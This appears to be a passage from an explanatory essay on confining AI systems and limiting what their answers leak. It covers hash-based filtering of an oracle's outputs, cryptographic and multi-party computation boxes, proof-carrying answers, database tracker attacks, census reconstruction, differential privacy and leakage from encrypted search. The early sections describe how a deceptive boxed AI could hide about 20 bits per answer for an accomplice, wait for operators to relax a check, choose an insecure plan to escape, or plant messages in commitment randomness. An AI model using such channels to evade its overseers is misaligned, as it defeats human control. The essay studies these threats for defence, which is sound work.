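5. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a quantity strays from its mean. For any positive t, it gives P(|N − μ| ≥ tμ) ≤ variance/(tμ)², which is less than 1/(t²μ).

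Setting t to 1 shows that the chance of having no survivors at all is less than 1/μ.

Suppose there are 10^18 acceptable outputs, 10^6 of them harmful, and the operators set m to 10^12. By the first claim, the chance that any harmful output survives is at most 10^6/10^12, or one in a million. By the second, about 10^6 acceptable outputs survive, and the chance that the number is off by 1% or more is less than 1 in 100. The oracle can choose among the survivors, so it has about 20 bits of choice, down from about 60. A larger m leaves it less:

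| m | Chance that a harmful output survives | Acceptable outputs left | Choice left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | at most 1 in 1,000 | about 10^9 | 29.9 bits |
| 10^12 | at most 1 in 10^6 | about 10^6 | 19.9 bits |
| 10^15 | at most 1 in 10^9 | about 1,000 | 10.0 bits |
| 10^17 | at most 1 in 10^11 | about 10 | 3.3 bits |

If m is as large as S, about one output survives on average, and the oracle's answer amounts to a random draw from the acceptable ones. But there is also a substantial chance that no output survives, in which case even an honest oracle would return nothing.

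The first claim assumes that the harmful outputs are the same whichever hash function the operators draw. This assumption is reasonable if an output does harm by itself, as a flawed design does. It fails if the oracle has an accomplice who knows the hash function and has agreed to read the survivors as a code, because any survivor could then carry a harmful message. The oracle could send such an accomplice about 20 bits per answer when m is 10^12.

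Choosing m is also difficult, because nobody can count S or D. Fischer suggests estimating S from similar problems that people have already solved. He argues that D must be far smaller, since a plan to take over the world is very hard to devise and few acceptable outputs could contain one. If the oracle returns nothing, the operators may be tempted to lower m, and Fischer warns that a deceptive oracle could be waiting for them to do so. He would prefer that nobody build such an oracle and regards the method as a last resort.

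### When ordinary answers are unsafe

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, objected in a comment on *How to safely use an optimizer* that harmful outputs may not be rare. In Gwern's example, the operators ask an oracle dozens of times for a plan to cure cancer, study every plan and find no sign of scheming. But all the plans use a type of database that comes with a default password, and none of them tells the operators to change it. The operators carry out one of the plans, and by the next day strangers have copied the oracle from the exposed backups and are sharing it online.

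The oracle did not cause this. Human programmers often make the same mistake, so many of the plans that pass the operators' test contain it, and picking one of those plans at random does not protect against it.

Fischer replied that removing a superintelligent adversary is still extremely useful, because accidents and human hackers are much easier to defend against. Operators could prevent this accident by keeping the oracle's computer off the internet and carrying out the plan on a different one. He agreed that the method suits only goals for which most acceptable outputs are safe.

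Gwern also argued that a single bit of choice could be enough. An oracle that wanted to escape could pick the less secure of two respectable databases. Another commenter answered, and Fischer agreed, that hashing doesn't let the oracle pick which bit to control. If two plans survive, the oracle has to choose between them as complete plans, and the hash function selected both at random.

How much this helps depends on how many plans survive. If a fraction q of acceptable plans are unsafe and n plans survive, the chance that the oracle has at least one unsafe plan to choose from is about

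1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 1%, the chance is about 2% for two survivors, 63% for 100, and nearly 100% for the million survivors in the earlier example. Reducing the survivors to one brings the risk back to 1%, but hashing can't make the answer safer than a random acceptable plan. The method seems better suited to proofs than to plans, since it is hard to see how a typical valid proof could harm anyone.

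### Running the system under encryption

The methods so far limit the information an answer can carry, but a computer also gives off heat and radio waves, which a clever enough system might use to send signals. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, also from 2010, Christiano proposed closing these channels with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it.

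In a toy version, the owner of two numbers, 5 and 7, wants a helper to add them without learning either one. The owner adds a secret 40 to the 5 and a secret 90 to the 7, and gives the helper 45 and 97. The helper returns 142, and the owner subtracts 130 to get 12. Fully homomorphic encryption can handle multiplication as well as addition, which is enough to run any program.

Christiano proposed encrypting the AI's program and running it in encrypted form. To anyone without the key, one encrypted program looks like any other of the same length. If the AI could detectably change the computer's heat or radio emissions, an observer could use the change to tell its encrypted program from a harmless one, and the encryption would have failed. The box is therefore as secure as the encryption, as long as the AI can't get the key. Christiano warned that the equipment that uses the key might leak it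 through radiation.

The checker also works on encrypted data. The operators decrypt one bit to learn whether an answer has passed, and if it has, they decrypt the answer. Encryption does not limit what they then read. Christiano noted that if a problem has several solutions, the AI can still influence people by choosing which to provide. Lysandre Terrisse, who has written several posts on cryptographic boxes, expects that even 256 decrypted bits would be too many if people examined them thoroughly.

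*The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI* (2024) considered slowdowns of up to a million times, and a later version of the essay gives a range of 1,000 to a million. A calculation that normally takes a day would take nearly three years at the low end and about 2,700 years at the high end. The later version suggests that with several breakthroughs in algorithms and specialised chips, the slowdown might fall to between 10 and 100 times.

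In July 2026, Terrisse's *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* proposed secure multi-party computation instead, a technique from the 1980s that divides the work among at least three computers. To share a secret number among three computers, its owner draws a random straight line whose height at position 0 is the secret. Each computer receives the line's height at a different position (1, 2 or 3). A line can be drawn through any one of these points and any possible secret, so one point reveals nothing about the secret. Any two points determine the line and therefore reveal the secret.

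The computers can add and multiply secrets without seeing them, which is enough to run any program. For addition, suppose they work with remainders after division by 11. A secret 4 with a slope of 3 gives the three computers 7, 10 and 2, and a secret 5 with a slope of 9 gives them 3, 1 and 10. Each computer adds its own two numbers, which gives 10, 0 and 1. These lie on a line with a slope of 1 and a height of 9 at position 0, and 9 is the sum of the secrets. Multiplication is harder because the product of two lines is a curve, so the computers have to exchange messages to get back to a line.

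Homomorphic encryption would fail if somebody found a fast way to solve the mathematical problems it relies on. The three-computer method doesn't rely on such problems, so it would withstand an observer with unlimited computing power. Terrisse tested it on Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation that can in principle run any program, and found that the game ran only three times slower than normal.

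That test kept all three sets of numbers on one machine. In real use the computers would have to be far apart, because anyone who obtained the numbers from two of them could reconstruct everything. Terrisse recommends at least a kilometre, since researchers have demonstrated covert channels that reach 87.5 metres. A message takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, and the computers generally must exchange messages at each successive layer of multiplications, so a billion layers would add about 55 minutes. The slowdown for a large AI system could therefore be very different from the one in the test.

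Terrisse's method, like Christiano's, protects the people and machines that run the program. But whoever combines the final numbers gets the AI's answer in plain form, including whatever the AI put into it.

### Answers that come with proofs

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) want AI systems to prove that their everyday answers are correct, because a model's average accuracy guarantees nothing about any particular answer. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* proposes training a model to prove each answer to a checking program by exchanging messages with it. Operators worried about hidden messages could keep this exchange inside the box and release only the answer. If the question has just one correct answer, with one permitted way to write it, the model's only remaining choice is whether to fail the check on purpose.

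Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, apply the idea to legal and regulatory decisions. Their scheme, proof-carrying output, works as follows:

1. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule, φ, that a program can evaluate. For an input x and an answer y, φ(x, y) is 1 if the answer complies and 0 if it doesn't.
2. The AI returns an answer with a proof that φ(x, y) = 1.
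3. The user has independent programs check the proof.
4. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the query, the rule, the answer, the proof, the checker's version and the time. The commitment goes on a ledger that nobody can alter afterwards. It hides its contents but prevents the user from changing them later.
5. The user reveals the proof only if there is an audit.

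Avni and colleagues built working examples for calculating tax, checking whether a self-driving car complies with its rules, and making recommendations transparent.

How much choice the AI has depends on φ. If the tax rules fix one amount for each set of inputs, only one answer passes. A rule that a car must keep its lane and stay below the speed limit accepts many manoeuvres, and an AI that could choose among 1,000 of them could hide about 10 bits in each answer. The authority that writes the rule therefore also decides, perhaps without realising it, how much the AI can hide in a compliant answer.

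The proof gives the AI further choices, but the user doesn't have to read it, because a program can check it and report only whether it is valid. The ledger is a less obvious risk. A commitment that hides its contents normally includes a random number. Avni and colleagues allow the user to be an AI agent, and an agent that picks this number itself could use it to hide a message, as Simmons's signer could, in a record that others may be able to read. But the ledger also commits the user to the exact answers, so auditors who later suspect a code can search the answers for it.

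Proof-carrying output covers only rules that its formal languages can express. Avni and colleagues exclude free-form prose and don't try to establish whether the inputs are genuine or the rule is the right one. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) considered restricting a possibly dangerous model to machine-checkable proofs. They judged that this was unlikely to work, partly because people know how to verify "almost none of the outputs" they might want. The compiler and processor in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* suggest that the range of checkable work has grown since then, at least in engineering. Hubinger and colleagues also objected that any checker is likely to have vulnerabilities, especially if a person eventually reads the output. Isolating a single proof would remove the system's choice of what that person reads, but only if the checker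 is sound.

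## A statistical database: how permitted answers add up to a private fact

Allowing only one valid answer leaves the system no choice of answer, but it cannot protect a secret that follows from several correct answers combined. This problem arises in statistical databases, which are boxed systems that answer questions about groups and keep individual records private.

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, use an invented college with 12 employees:

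| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | $20,000 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | $15,000 |
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |
| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | $15,000 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | $18,000 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | $22,000 |
| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | $10,000 |
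| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | $18,000 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | $3,000 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | $20,000 |
| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |
| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | $3,000 |

The database won't show this table to anyone, but it will count the members of a group or add up their salaries. An asker knows that Dodd is a woman and a professor of computer science, and wants to know what she earns. The asker requests two totals:

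- All the women together earn $90,000.
- All the women except computer science professors earn $75,000.

The difference is $15,000. Head counts of five and four confirm that it belongs to one person, who must be Dodd.

As with the PIN checker, no single answer contains excess information. The leak occurs because the questions together divide the possibilities more finely than any one of them does.

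### Trackers

An obvious defence is to refuse questions about small groups. If the smallest permitted group has k members and the database has n records, the database must also refuse questions about groups of more than n − k. Otherwise an asker could find the total for female computer science professors by subtracting the total for everyone else, $179,000, from the total for everyone, $194,000. With 12 employees and k set to 2, the database answers questions about groups of 2 to 10 people. The groups of five and four women are both within these limits, so the attack on Dodd still works.

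Denning and colleagues credit this kind of attack to Jan Schlörer, who called the padding group a tracker. The asker splits what they know about the target into two parts, here "woman" and "computer science professor", and asks about people who fit the first part but not the second. The asker has to find a new tracker for each new target.

Denning and colleagues went further and found a general tracker, a single group that works against every target. Any group with between 2k and n − 2k members will do. With k at 2, that means four to eight people, so the seven men qualify. To find Dodd's salary, the asker takes these steps:

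1. Ask for the men's total, $104,000, and the women's total, $90,000. Everyone together therefore earns $194,000.
2. Ask for the total for everyone who is a man or a female computer science professor. These eight people earn $119,000.
3. Ask for the total for everyone who is a woman or a female computer science professor. These are the same five women, who earn $90,000.
4. Add the last two totals and subtract the total for everyone: 119,000 + 90,000 − 194,000 = 15,000.

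The second and third steps together count the target twice and everybody else once, so the subtraction leaves only the target. If C is the forbidden small group, T is the tracker and q is the total for a group, then

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone)

The tracker is large enough that adding it to the small group meets the lower limit, and small enough that the combined group never exceeds the upper limit. The asker can reuse the same tracker of seven men to find any other employee's salary.

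Raising k doesn't help much. A general tracker can exist as long as k is at most a quarter of n, and a method using two trackers works up to a third. With k at 4, the college's database answers questions only about groups of four to eight people. It still reveals that the four mathematicians earn $83,000 in total, and that the mathematicians plus any female computer science professors earn $98,000. The difference is Dodd's $15,000 salary. (The full method takes two more questions, in case the target also belongs to the padding group.) At this setting, the database refuses most group sizes and is of little use for statistics.

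Trackers are also easy to find in a database whose records are varied enough to be worth studying. A general tracker must exist if the records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes and k is at most n/4. Schlörer found that ten or fewer characteristics were enough to single out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records in a medical database. He also calculated that if every value of a characteristic were equally common, which is seldom true of real data, more than 99% of possible groups would often be trackers, so an asker could simply guess one.

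Denning and colleagues concluded that a database cannot keep individual records completely secret while giving exact statistics for arbitrary groups. Dorothy Denning later proposed giving approximate answers, each calculated from a random sample of the group, so that an asker couldn't control exactly whose records were used. The relative error is small for large groups and grows as the group shrinks.

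### How much error protects the records

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out in 2003 how large the errors have to be. In their model, each of n people has one secret bit, such as whether they earn more than $20,000. The asker names any group, and the database replies with the number of 1s in it, with an error of at most E.

Suppose first that the asker can ask about every possible group. They can then recover almost all the bits unless E is a sizeable fraction of n, by a short argument:

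1. The asker searches for any list of n bits that agrees with every reply to within E. The true list does, so the search will find at least one.
2. Take the people whose bit is 1 in the true list but 0 in the list the asker found. The true count for this group is its full size, and the count from the found list is 0. Both are within E of the same reply, so the group has at most 2E members.
3. The same reasoning applies to people whose bit is 0 in the true list and 1 in the found list.
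4. The two lists therefore differ for at most 4E people.

With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the asker gets at least 960 of the bits right. This holds for any errors within that limit.

Nobody can ask 2^1,000 questions, but the attack in Dinur and Nissim's second result needs far fewer. If the errors are much smaller than √n, a standard optimisation method can recover nearly all the bits in a reasonable time from the answers to roughly n × (log n)² questions about randomly chosen groups. For a database of 10,000 people, √n is 100, so to prevent this the operator must either accept errors of at least around 100 or answer fewer questions. An error of 100 hardly matters in a count of 5,000 people, but it makes a count of 50 useless.

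### Reconstructing the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census, many of them for single blocks, which can have as few as one resident. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone could infer the underlying records from the published tables. Most of the team were current or former bureau employees.

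The bureau had protected the records by swapping some households between areas before it made the tables. It still considered the resulting file too sensitive to publish, except as a 10% sample that identified only areas with at least 100,000 people. Abowd and colleagues tried to rebuild all 308,745,538 records in that file from 34 of the published tables.

Each published count is a sum over records, so the tables form a large set of equations. Software then searches for a list of people that satisfies all of them. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, has only one resident, so this is easy to do by hand. One table gives the resident's race as White, another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he isn't Hispanic. No single table contains all of this. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, has 16 residents, and only one list of 16 people fits its tables.

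To test how reliable a reconstruction is, the researchers calculated how much two lists could differ if both fitted the tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list fits when ages are grouped into 38 bands. An attacker could establish this from the published tables alone. Nationwide, any other solution could differ from theirs in at most 20.1% of records. Using fewer tables makes the reconstruction less certain, as Dinur and Nissim's result would suggest. When the researchers left out two of the 34 tables, the number of people in blocks with a unique solution fell from 97 million to 83 million.

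The reconstructed records have no names, so the second stage of the attack matched them by block, sex and age to lists of named people to learn each matched person's race and ethnicity. The researchers tried commercial lists from around 2010. They also tried a list of identities, sexes and ages from the census itself, to represent a very well-informed attacker. They checked the results against people's real census responses and compared them with two methods of guessing, one that always picks the most common race and ethnicity in the block and one that picks at random in proportion to how common each is.

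| | Commercial lists | Census list |
|---|---|---|
| People matched | 166.1 million | 267.8 million |
| Matches confirmed correct | 68.5 million | 208.5 million |
| Accuracy of the reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy of guessing the commonest | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| Accuracy of guessing in proportion | 39.9% | 66.3% |

Much of the gap between the columns comes from errors in the commercial lists, which often had people at the wrong address. But in both columns, guessing the most common race and ethnicity does about as well as the reconstruction.

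Critics had made this point about earlier versions of the study, which put confirmed matches at about 179 million, or 58% of the population. According to *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), John Abowd, then the bureau's chief scientist, had told a court that the results were "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming". Ruggles and Van Riper, in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, replied that neighbours tend to resemble one another, so assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right 77.8% of the time. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, made similar guesses from real census data and called the procedure a "non-attack", because census data is supposed to support such inferences.

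Abowd and colleagues accept the comparison but argue that it covers the wrong people. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White alone, so anyone can guess that a particular resident is White, and the guess would be just as good if that resident had never filled in the form. They count an inference as a leak only if an attacker could not have made it without that person's record in the data.

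They therefore looked at the about 3.4 million people who differ from the most common race and ethnicity in their block, are the only person there of their sex and age band, and live where only one list fits the tables. With the census list, the attack matched 2.4 million of them and got race and ethnicity right for 95.2% of those. Guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity was right for 2.5% of the people it covered, and guessing in proportion to each group's share of the block was right for 20.2%. With the commercial lists, the attack was right for 95.4%, but that was only 560,000 people.

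In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objected instead that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each assigning different identities, so a match based on one of them proves nothing. The later calculation answers this objection for the 97 million people in blocks with a unique solution, but not for everyone else.

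The large totals are therefore poor evidence of a leak, because guessing would produce similar totals. The results for people who stand out from their neighbours are much stronger evidence. An attacker could have learned the race and ethnicity of at least half a million of these people using lists on sale at the time, and of millions more with better lists.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

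Another defence is an auditor, a program that reviews each question alongside the earlier answers and refuses to reply if the answer would reveal somebody's record, though the refusal itself can reveal that record.

Suppose the asker requests the highest salary among Engel, Flynn and Jones, the three people in statistics, and the database returns $22,000. The asker then requests the higher of Engel's and Jones's salaries. The true answer, $20,000, would reveal that Flynn earns $22,000, so the auditor refuses to give it.

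The asker can infer Flynn's salary from the refusal. If Engel or Jones had been earning $22,000, the second answer would also have been $22,000, and the auditor would have allowed it because it left open which of them earned that much. The auditor refuses only when Flynn is the sole top earner, so a refusal means that Flynn earns $22,000. If each of the three was equally likely to be the sole top earner, the second exchange carries 0.92 bits of information about which of them it is, even though the database withheld the only answer that would have identified Flynn.

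In 2005, Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed a solution they called simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to refuse a new question without looking at its true answer. It may use only that question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the asker already has. The asker could therefore run the same procedure and predict the decision, so they learn nothing new from a refusal.

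In the example, a simulatable auditor considers every set of salaries that fits the first reply. Flynn alone earns $22,000 in some of them, and a truthful second answer would then expose her. The auditor therefore refuses the second question no matter who earns the most. The drawback is that it also refuses in the two out of three cases where the answer would have identified nobody.

Totals are easier to audit in this way. If salaries could be any number, whether a set of totals reveals one of them would depend only on which groups the asker chose, not on the amounts. After giving the women's total, an auditor would therefore refuse the total for women other than computer science professors, whatever Dodd earned. It would have to keep a record of every asker's questions, because two people could each request one total and combine the answers. Lampson's first rule forbids a confined program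 from keeping such a record, so the operators of a boxed system would need to run the auditor as a separate, trusted program.

Protecting only exact salaries is also a weak standard, because an asker who learns that Dodd earns between $14,900 and $15,100 has still learned private information. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim therefore also studied a stricter auditor, which refuses a question if the answer could change by more than a fixed factor the asker's odds that a person's salary falls within any given range.

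### Differential privacy

In Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, the starting point is that private data can leak even when the operators fully control who has access to it. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much any one person's record can affect the answers. A system M that adds randomness to its answers is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers,

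P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. When ε is 0.1, changing one person's record can raise the probability of any answer by at most about 11%. When ε is 1, the change can multiply that probability by at most about 2.7. When ε is 10, the limit is about 22,000, which guarantees very little by itself. When ε is 0, the answers don't depend on anyone's record, so they are useless.

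Randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s, is a simple example. A firm wants to know how many of its 1,000 staff have applied for jobs elsewhere. Each person privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

Someone who has applied elsewhere says "yes" with probability ½ + ¼, or ¾. Someone who hasn't says "yes" with probability ¼. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln(3), or about 1.10. If the boss initially thought there was a 20% chance that an employee had applied, a "yes" raises it to 43%, but the employee can always say the answer came from the coin.

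The firm can still estimate the total. If a fraction p of the staff have applied, the expected fraction of "yes" replies is

¼ + p/2

so 350 "yes" replies out of 1,000 suggest that p is 20%, or 200 people. The coins make this estimate uncertain, with a standard error of about 27 people, whereas truthful replies would have given the exact number.

### Adding up the privacy loss

Suppose the boss repeats the survey with new coin flips. Somebody who has applied elsewhere says "yes" both times with probability 9/16, and somebody who hasn't does so with probability 1/16. The ratio is 9, so ε is ln(9), which is twice ln(3). After five "yes" replies in a row, the boss's suspicion rises from 20% to 98%.

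The rule applies to any two answers that use independent randomness, because the probability of getting both is the product of their separate probabilities. Changing one person's record multiplies the first probability by at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it multiplies the product by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The losses add up even if the asker chooses the second question after seeing the first answer, as the PIN thief did, because the second limit applies to whichever question they pick.

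An operator can therefore set a query budget as a total ε. Each answer uses up some of it, and the system stops answering when none is left. If the operator publishes how much ε each answer uses, an asker can work out when the budget will run out, so the refusal reveals nothing about the records. If askers might share their answers, they must all draw on one budget.

A common way to protect a total is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. The average size of the noise is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person's record can change the total. Suppose that salaries in the college must be between zero and $25,000, and that the operator divides a budget of 1 equally between the two totals that exposed Dodd. Each total then has an average error of $50,000. When the asker subtracts one from the other, the result is off from Dodd's $15,000 by an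 average of $75,000.

The women's total of $90,000 is also useless, since its average error is $50,000. But an employer with 10,000 staff on the same average pay would have a payroll of about $162 million, and the same noise would change it by about 0.03%. The protection therefore reduces accuracy much less for large groups than for small ones.

The number of questions matters as much as the size of the group. If an operator divides a budget of 1 equally among k head counts, each count has an average error of k people, so 1,000 questions give an average error of 1,000 people per count. If the operator accepts a tiny probability that the limit fails, the noise needed grows only about as fast as √k. This is close to the best possible, since Dinur and Nissim showed that errors much smaller than √n cannot protect n people from a long series of questions.

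### Accuracy and the census

The Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. When Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 method to the 2010 data and repeated their attack, its accuracy on people who stood out from their neighbours fell from 95.2% to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for guessing in proportion. Swapping half of all households between areas protected these people much less, leaving the attack 77.9% accurate.

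The noise affected small places most. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, 8% of the protected records matched a real response on sex, age band, race and ethnicity, compared with 76% in blocks with 1,000 or more. Abowd and colleagues consider the results accurate enough for redrawing voting districts, which combine many blocks. Ruggles (2024), in *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong*, objects that the method deliberately adds error to every population figure for any area smaller than a state, including cities and counties.

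On 4 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, declared in an order that "any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies". The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) reports that the order took effect immediately, without public comment. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) confirms that the bureau's recent methods had included differentially private noise.

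The bureau must now coarsen its data, for example by merging categories or areas. According to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), it may suppress figures only if nothing else would preserve privacy. In NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), Abowd predicts that coarsening will drastically reduce the detail in the 2030 redistricting data, and that most political mapmakers would find the result unusable. The department told NPR that it preferred coarsening to maintain public confidence in the data. By August, the order had led to an indefinite delay in the American Community Survey, according to the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026).

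Coarsening gives an attacker fewer equations to solve, but the remaining figures are exact, so he can still subtract one from another. If the college withheld the total for Dodd, its one female computer science professor, but published the totals for all women and for all women except her, it would still reveal her salary. Suppressing one figure safely often means suppressing others too.

### Language models with a privacy budget

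The same conflict arises when AI systems answer in words. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues (2025) found that AI answers that are harmless individually can together reveal withheld information. They also proved that bounding this leakage makes the answers less useful.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied a differential privacy budget to a language model in *Private-RAG*. Their system retrieves relevant documents from a private collection and gives them to the model with the user's question. Counting every answer against one shared budget would exhaust it quickly, so they track each document's privacy loss separately. A document's loss grows only when the system retrieves it, and a document that has reached its limit can no longer contribute to answers.

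In their tests, the system could give useful answers to hundreds of questions with a total ε of about 10. That is a weak guarantee in the worst case, since it allows one document to make some set of answers about 22,000 times more likely. The separate budgets also work best when questions are spread across the collection. If most users ask about the same few documents, the budgets for those documents will run out first.

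## Encrypted search and encrypted chat: what query patterns reveal without the words

Encryption protects against onlookers, whereas the danger in the statistical database came from the people asking the questions. If the hospital encrypts everything that passes between the doctor and its boxed system, the visitor in the corridor can't read the questions or answers, but may still be able to see how long each reply is, when it arrives, and whether the doctor has asked the same thing before.

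These details are revealing because people don't ask questions at random. A few questions are far more common than the rest, people repeat themselves, and one question often leads to another. Encryption hides the words but not these habits, so an observer who knows the habits can sometimes infer the words.

### Matching labels to questions

Suppose the staff of a ward ask the system only four questions, in these proportions:

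- "Is a bed free?" (60%)
- "Are the test results back?" (20%)
- "Is the pharmacy open?" (15%)
- "Is the chaplain in?" (5%)

The encryption turns each question into a meaningless label, and the same question always gets the same label. The visitor, who knows how often each question is asked, records 100 encrypted questions and counts 59 of label K, 21 of R, 14 of D and 6 of W.

There are 24 ways to match four labels to four questions. If the questions were equally common, the counts wouldn't favour any of them. As it is, the best guess pairs the commonest label with the commonest question and so on down the list. The pair most likely to be the wrong way round is R and D, but the observed counts are more probable under the visitor's matching than under the swapped one by a factor of

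(0.20 / 0.15)^(21 − 14) ≈ 7.5

The matching becomes more reliable with more questions. With 100 questions, the visitor would swap the test results and the pharmacy about one time in five, but with 1,000 this would happen less than one time in 200.

From then on, the visitor can read every question. Each question reveals 1.53 bits on average, the entropy of the four proportions. The rarest reveals the most, 4.32 bits, and is probably also the one a patient's family would least want a stranger to know about.

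The order of questions can help identify them even if all four are equally common and counting them is useless. Staff who learn that the test results are back may then ask about the pharmacy, so a visitor who notices that D usually follows R can guess which two questions these are.

A system can prevent this kind of matching by encrypting each question afresh, as ordinary web encryption does, so that no label repeats. But a server that searches encrypted files usually needs the repeated label to find the right entry quickly.

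### The AOL search log

A repeated label that stands for a person, rather than a question, can also reveal who that person is. In 2006 the internet company AOL released 20 million web searches, with a number in place of each user's name. *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, a New York Times article (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006), reported that user 4417749 had made hundreds of searches over three months, including "numb fingers", "60 single men" and "dog that urinates on everything".

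Other searches were for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular subdivision, and several people called Arnold. The reporters traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who recognised them when a reporter read some aloud (quoted in Schneier, 2006, *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*).

Many people might search for a landscaper in Lilburn or for someone named Arnold. Because the same number was attached to both searches, the reporters could tell that one person had made them and combine clues that were weak on their own, much as the asker combined two totals to find Dodd's salary. But Arnold also often looked up her friends' illnesses, so someone who identified her correctly would still have been wrong to treat every medical search as a fact about her own health.

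### Access patterns in searchable encryption

Suppose a firm wants to keep its email on a cloud provider's server without letting the provider read it. The firm encrypts the emails and an index of the words in them. To search for a word, the firm's software turns the word into a label, and the server returns the encrypted emails listed under that label. The provider can't read the label or the emails, but it can see which emails the server returned. Cryptographers call this the access pattern.

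Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu (2012), in *Access Pattern disclosure on Searchable Encryption*, showed how an observer could use it. In their illustration, a collection of documents about baseball often contains the words "New", "York" and "Yankees". Suppose an observer expects "New" and "York" to appear together in 30% of the documents, "New" and "Yankees" in 20%, and "York" and "Yankees" in 18%. The observer then sees three labels whose results overlap as follows:

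- P and Q share 28% of the documents.
- P and S share 19%.
- Q and S share 15%.

The observer scores each possible matching by adding up the squared differences between the observed and expected overlaps, so a higher score means a worse fit. If P is "New", Q is "York" and S is "Yankees", the score in percentage points is 2² + 1² + 3², or 14. Swapping "New" and "York" raises it to 30, and the other matchings score even higher.

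With many labels, no known method quickly finds the best matching in every case. Islam and colleagues used an approximate method that starts with a guess and improves it through small random changes. They tested it on 30,109 emails sent by employees of Enron, an American energy company, with 150 searches for words drawn from the 1,500 most common. The method identified nearly 80% of the searches, even when none were known beforehand, and no experiment took more than 14 hours on a desktop computer.

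But in that experiment the researchers gave the program exact figures for how often each pair of words appeared together in the emails it was attacking. Accuracy fell when they added errors to those figures. They also used artificial searches, because they found no record of what Enron's staff had searched for. They drew words at random, without repeats, and made each word's chance inversely proportional to its frequency rank, so the tenth most common word was a tenth as likely to be drawn as the most common.

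*Revisiting Leakage Abuse Attacks* (Blackstone, Kamara and Moataz, 2020) found that the 2012 attack needs an observer who already has more than 95% of the documents and knows 5% of the searches. A former employee who kept a copy of the firm's email might qualify, but a cloud provider normally wouldn't.

### What changed with real query logs

For nearly a decade, researchers tested such attacks on made-up searches. In *SoK*, Kamara, Kati and colleagues (2021) introduced LEAKER, a program that tests the main attacks on any collection of data, and ran it on real people's search logs. Some attacks did better than earlier tests had suggested, and others did worse.

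In *All About That Data* (2022), a talk on the results, Kamara and colleagues rated the risk by what the observer sees, and called their ratings subjective. They rated it low if the observer sees only how many documents each search returns, or how many two searches share, and an attack then needs extensive knowledge of the data. Islam and colleagues' method relies on such overlaps. They rated the risk high if the observer sees which documents come back, or the size of each one, and newer attacks then succeed with much less knowledge.

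The real logs also contradicted two beliefs about search words. Kamara and colleagues gave a log from TAIR, a plant genetics database, as a counterexample to the belief that rare words are safe, a belief based on earlier attacks having failed on them. The average search word in that log appeared in only 1.54 documents. In the Gmail data, the average search word appeared in 326 emails, which contradicts the belief that people usually search their email for one specific message and so use rare words.

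Most earlier work also assumed that each search is independent of the one before. In *MAPLE* (2024), Kamara and colleagues dropped this assumption and studied observers who can tell only when a search repeats an earlier one. The observer uses a sample of searches to estimate how often one word follows another. Kamara's team tried four versions of the attack on 50,000 searches from the AOL and TAIR logs. The table gives the median share of searches identified by whichever version did best.

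| Query log | The sample includes the exact searches under attack | The sample does not include them |
|---|---|---|
| TAIR | 99.1% | 3.4% |
| AOL | 66.7% | 0.8% |

In the first column, the observer has a plaintext copy of the sequence they are trying to recover. Without that copy, the attacks mostly fail. The habits that make a person's searches recognisable seem to be largely individual, so knowing how other people search helps little. The visitor on the ward succeeded because there were only four questions and they knew exactly how often that ward asked each one.

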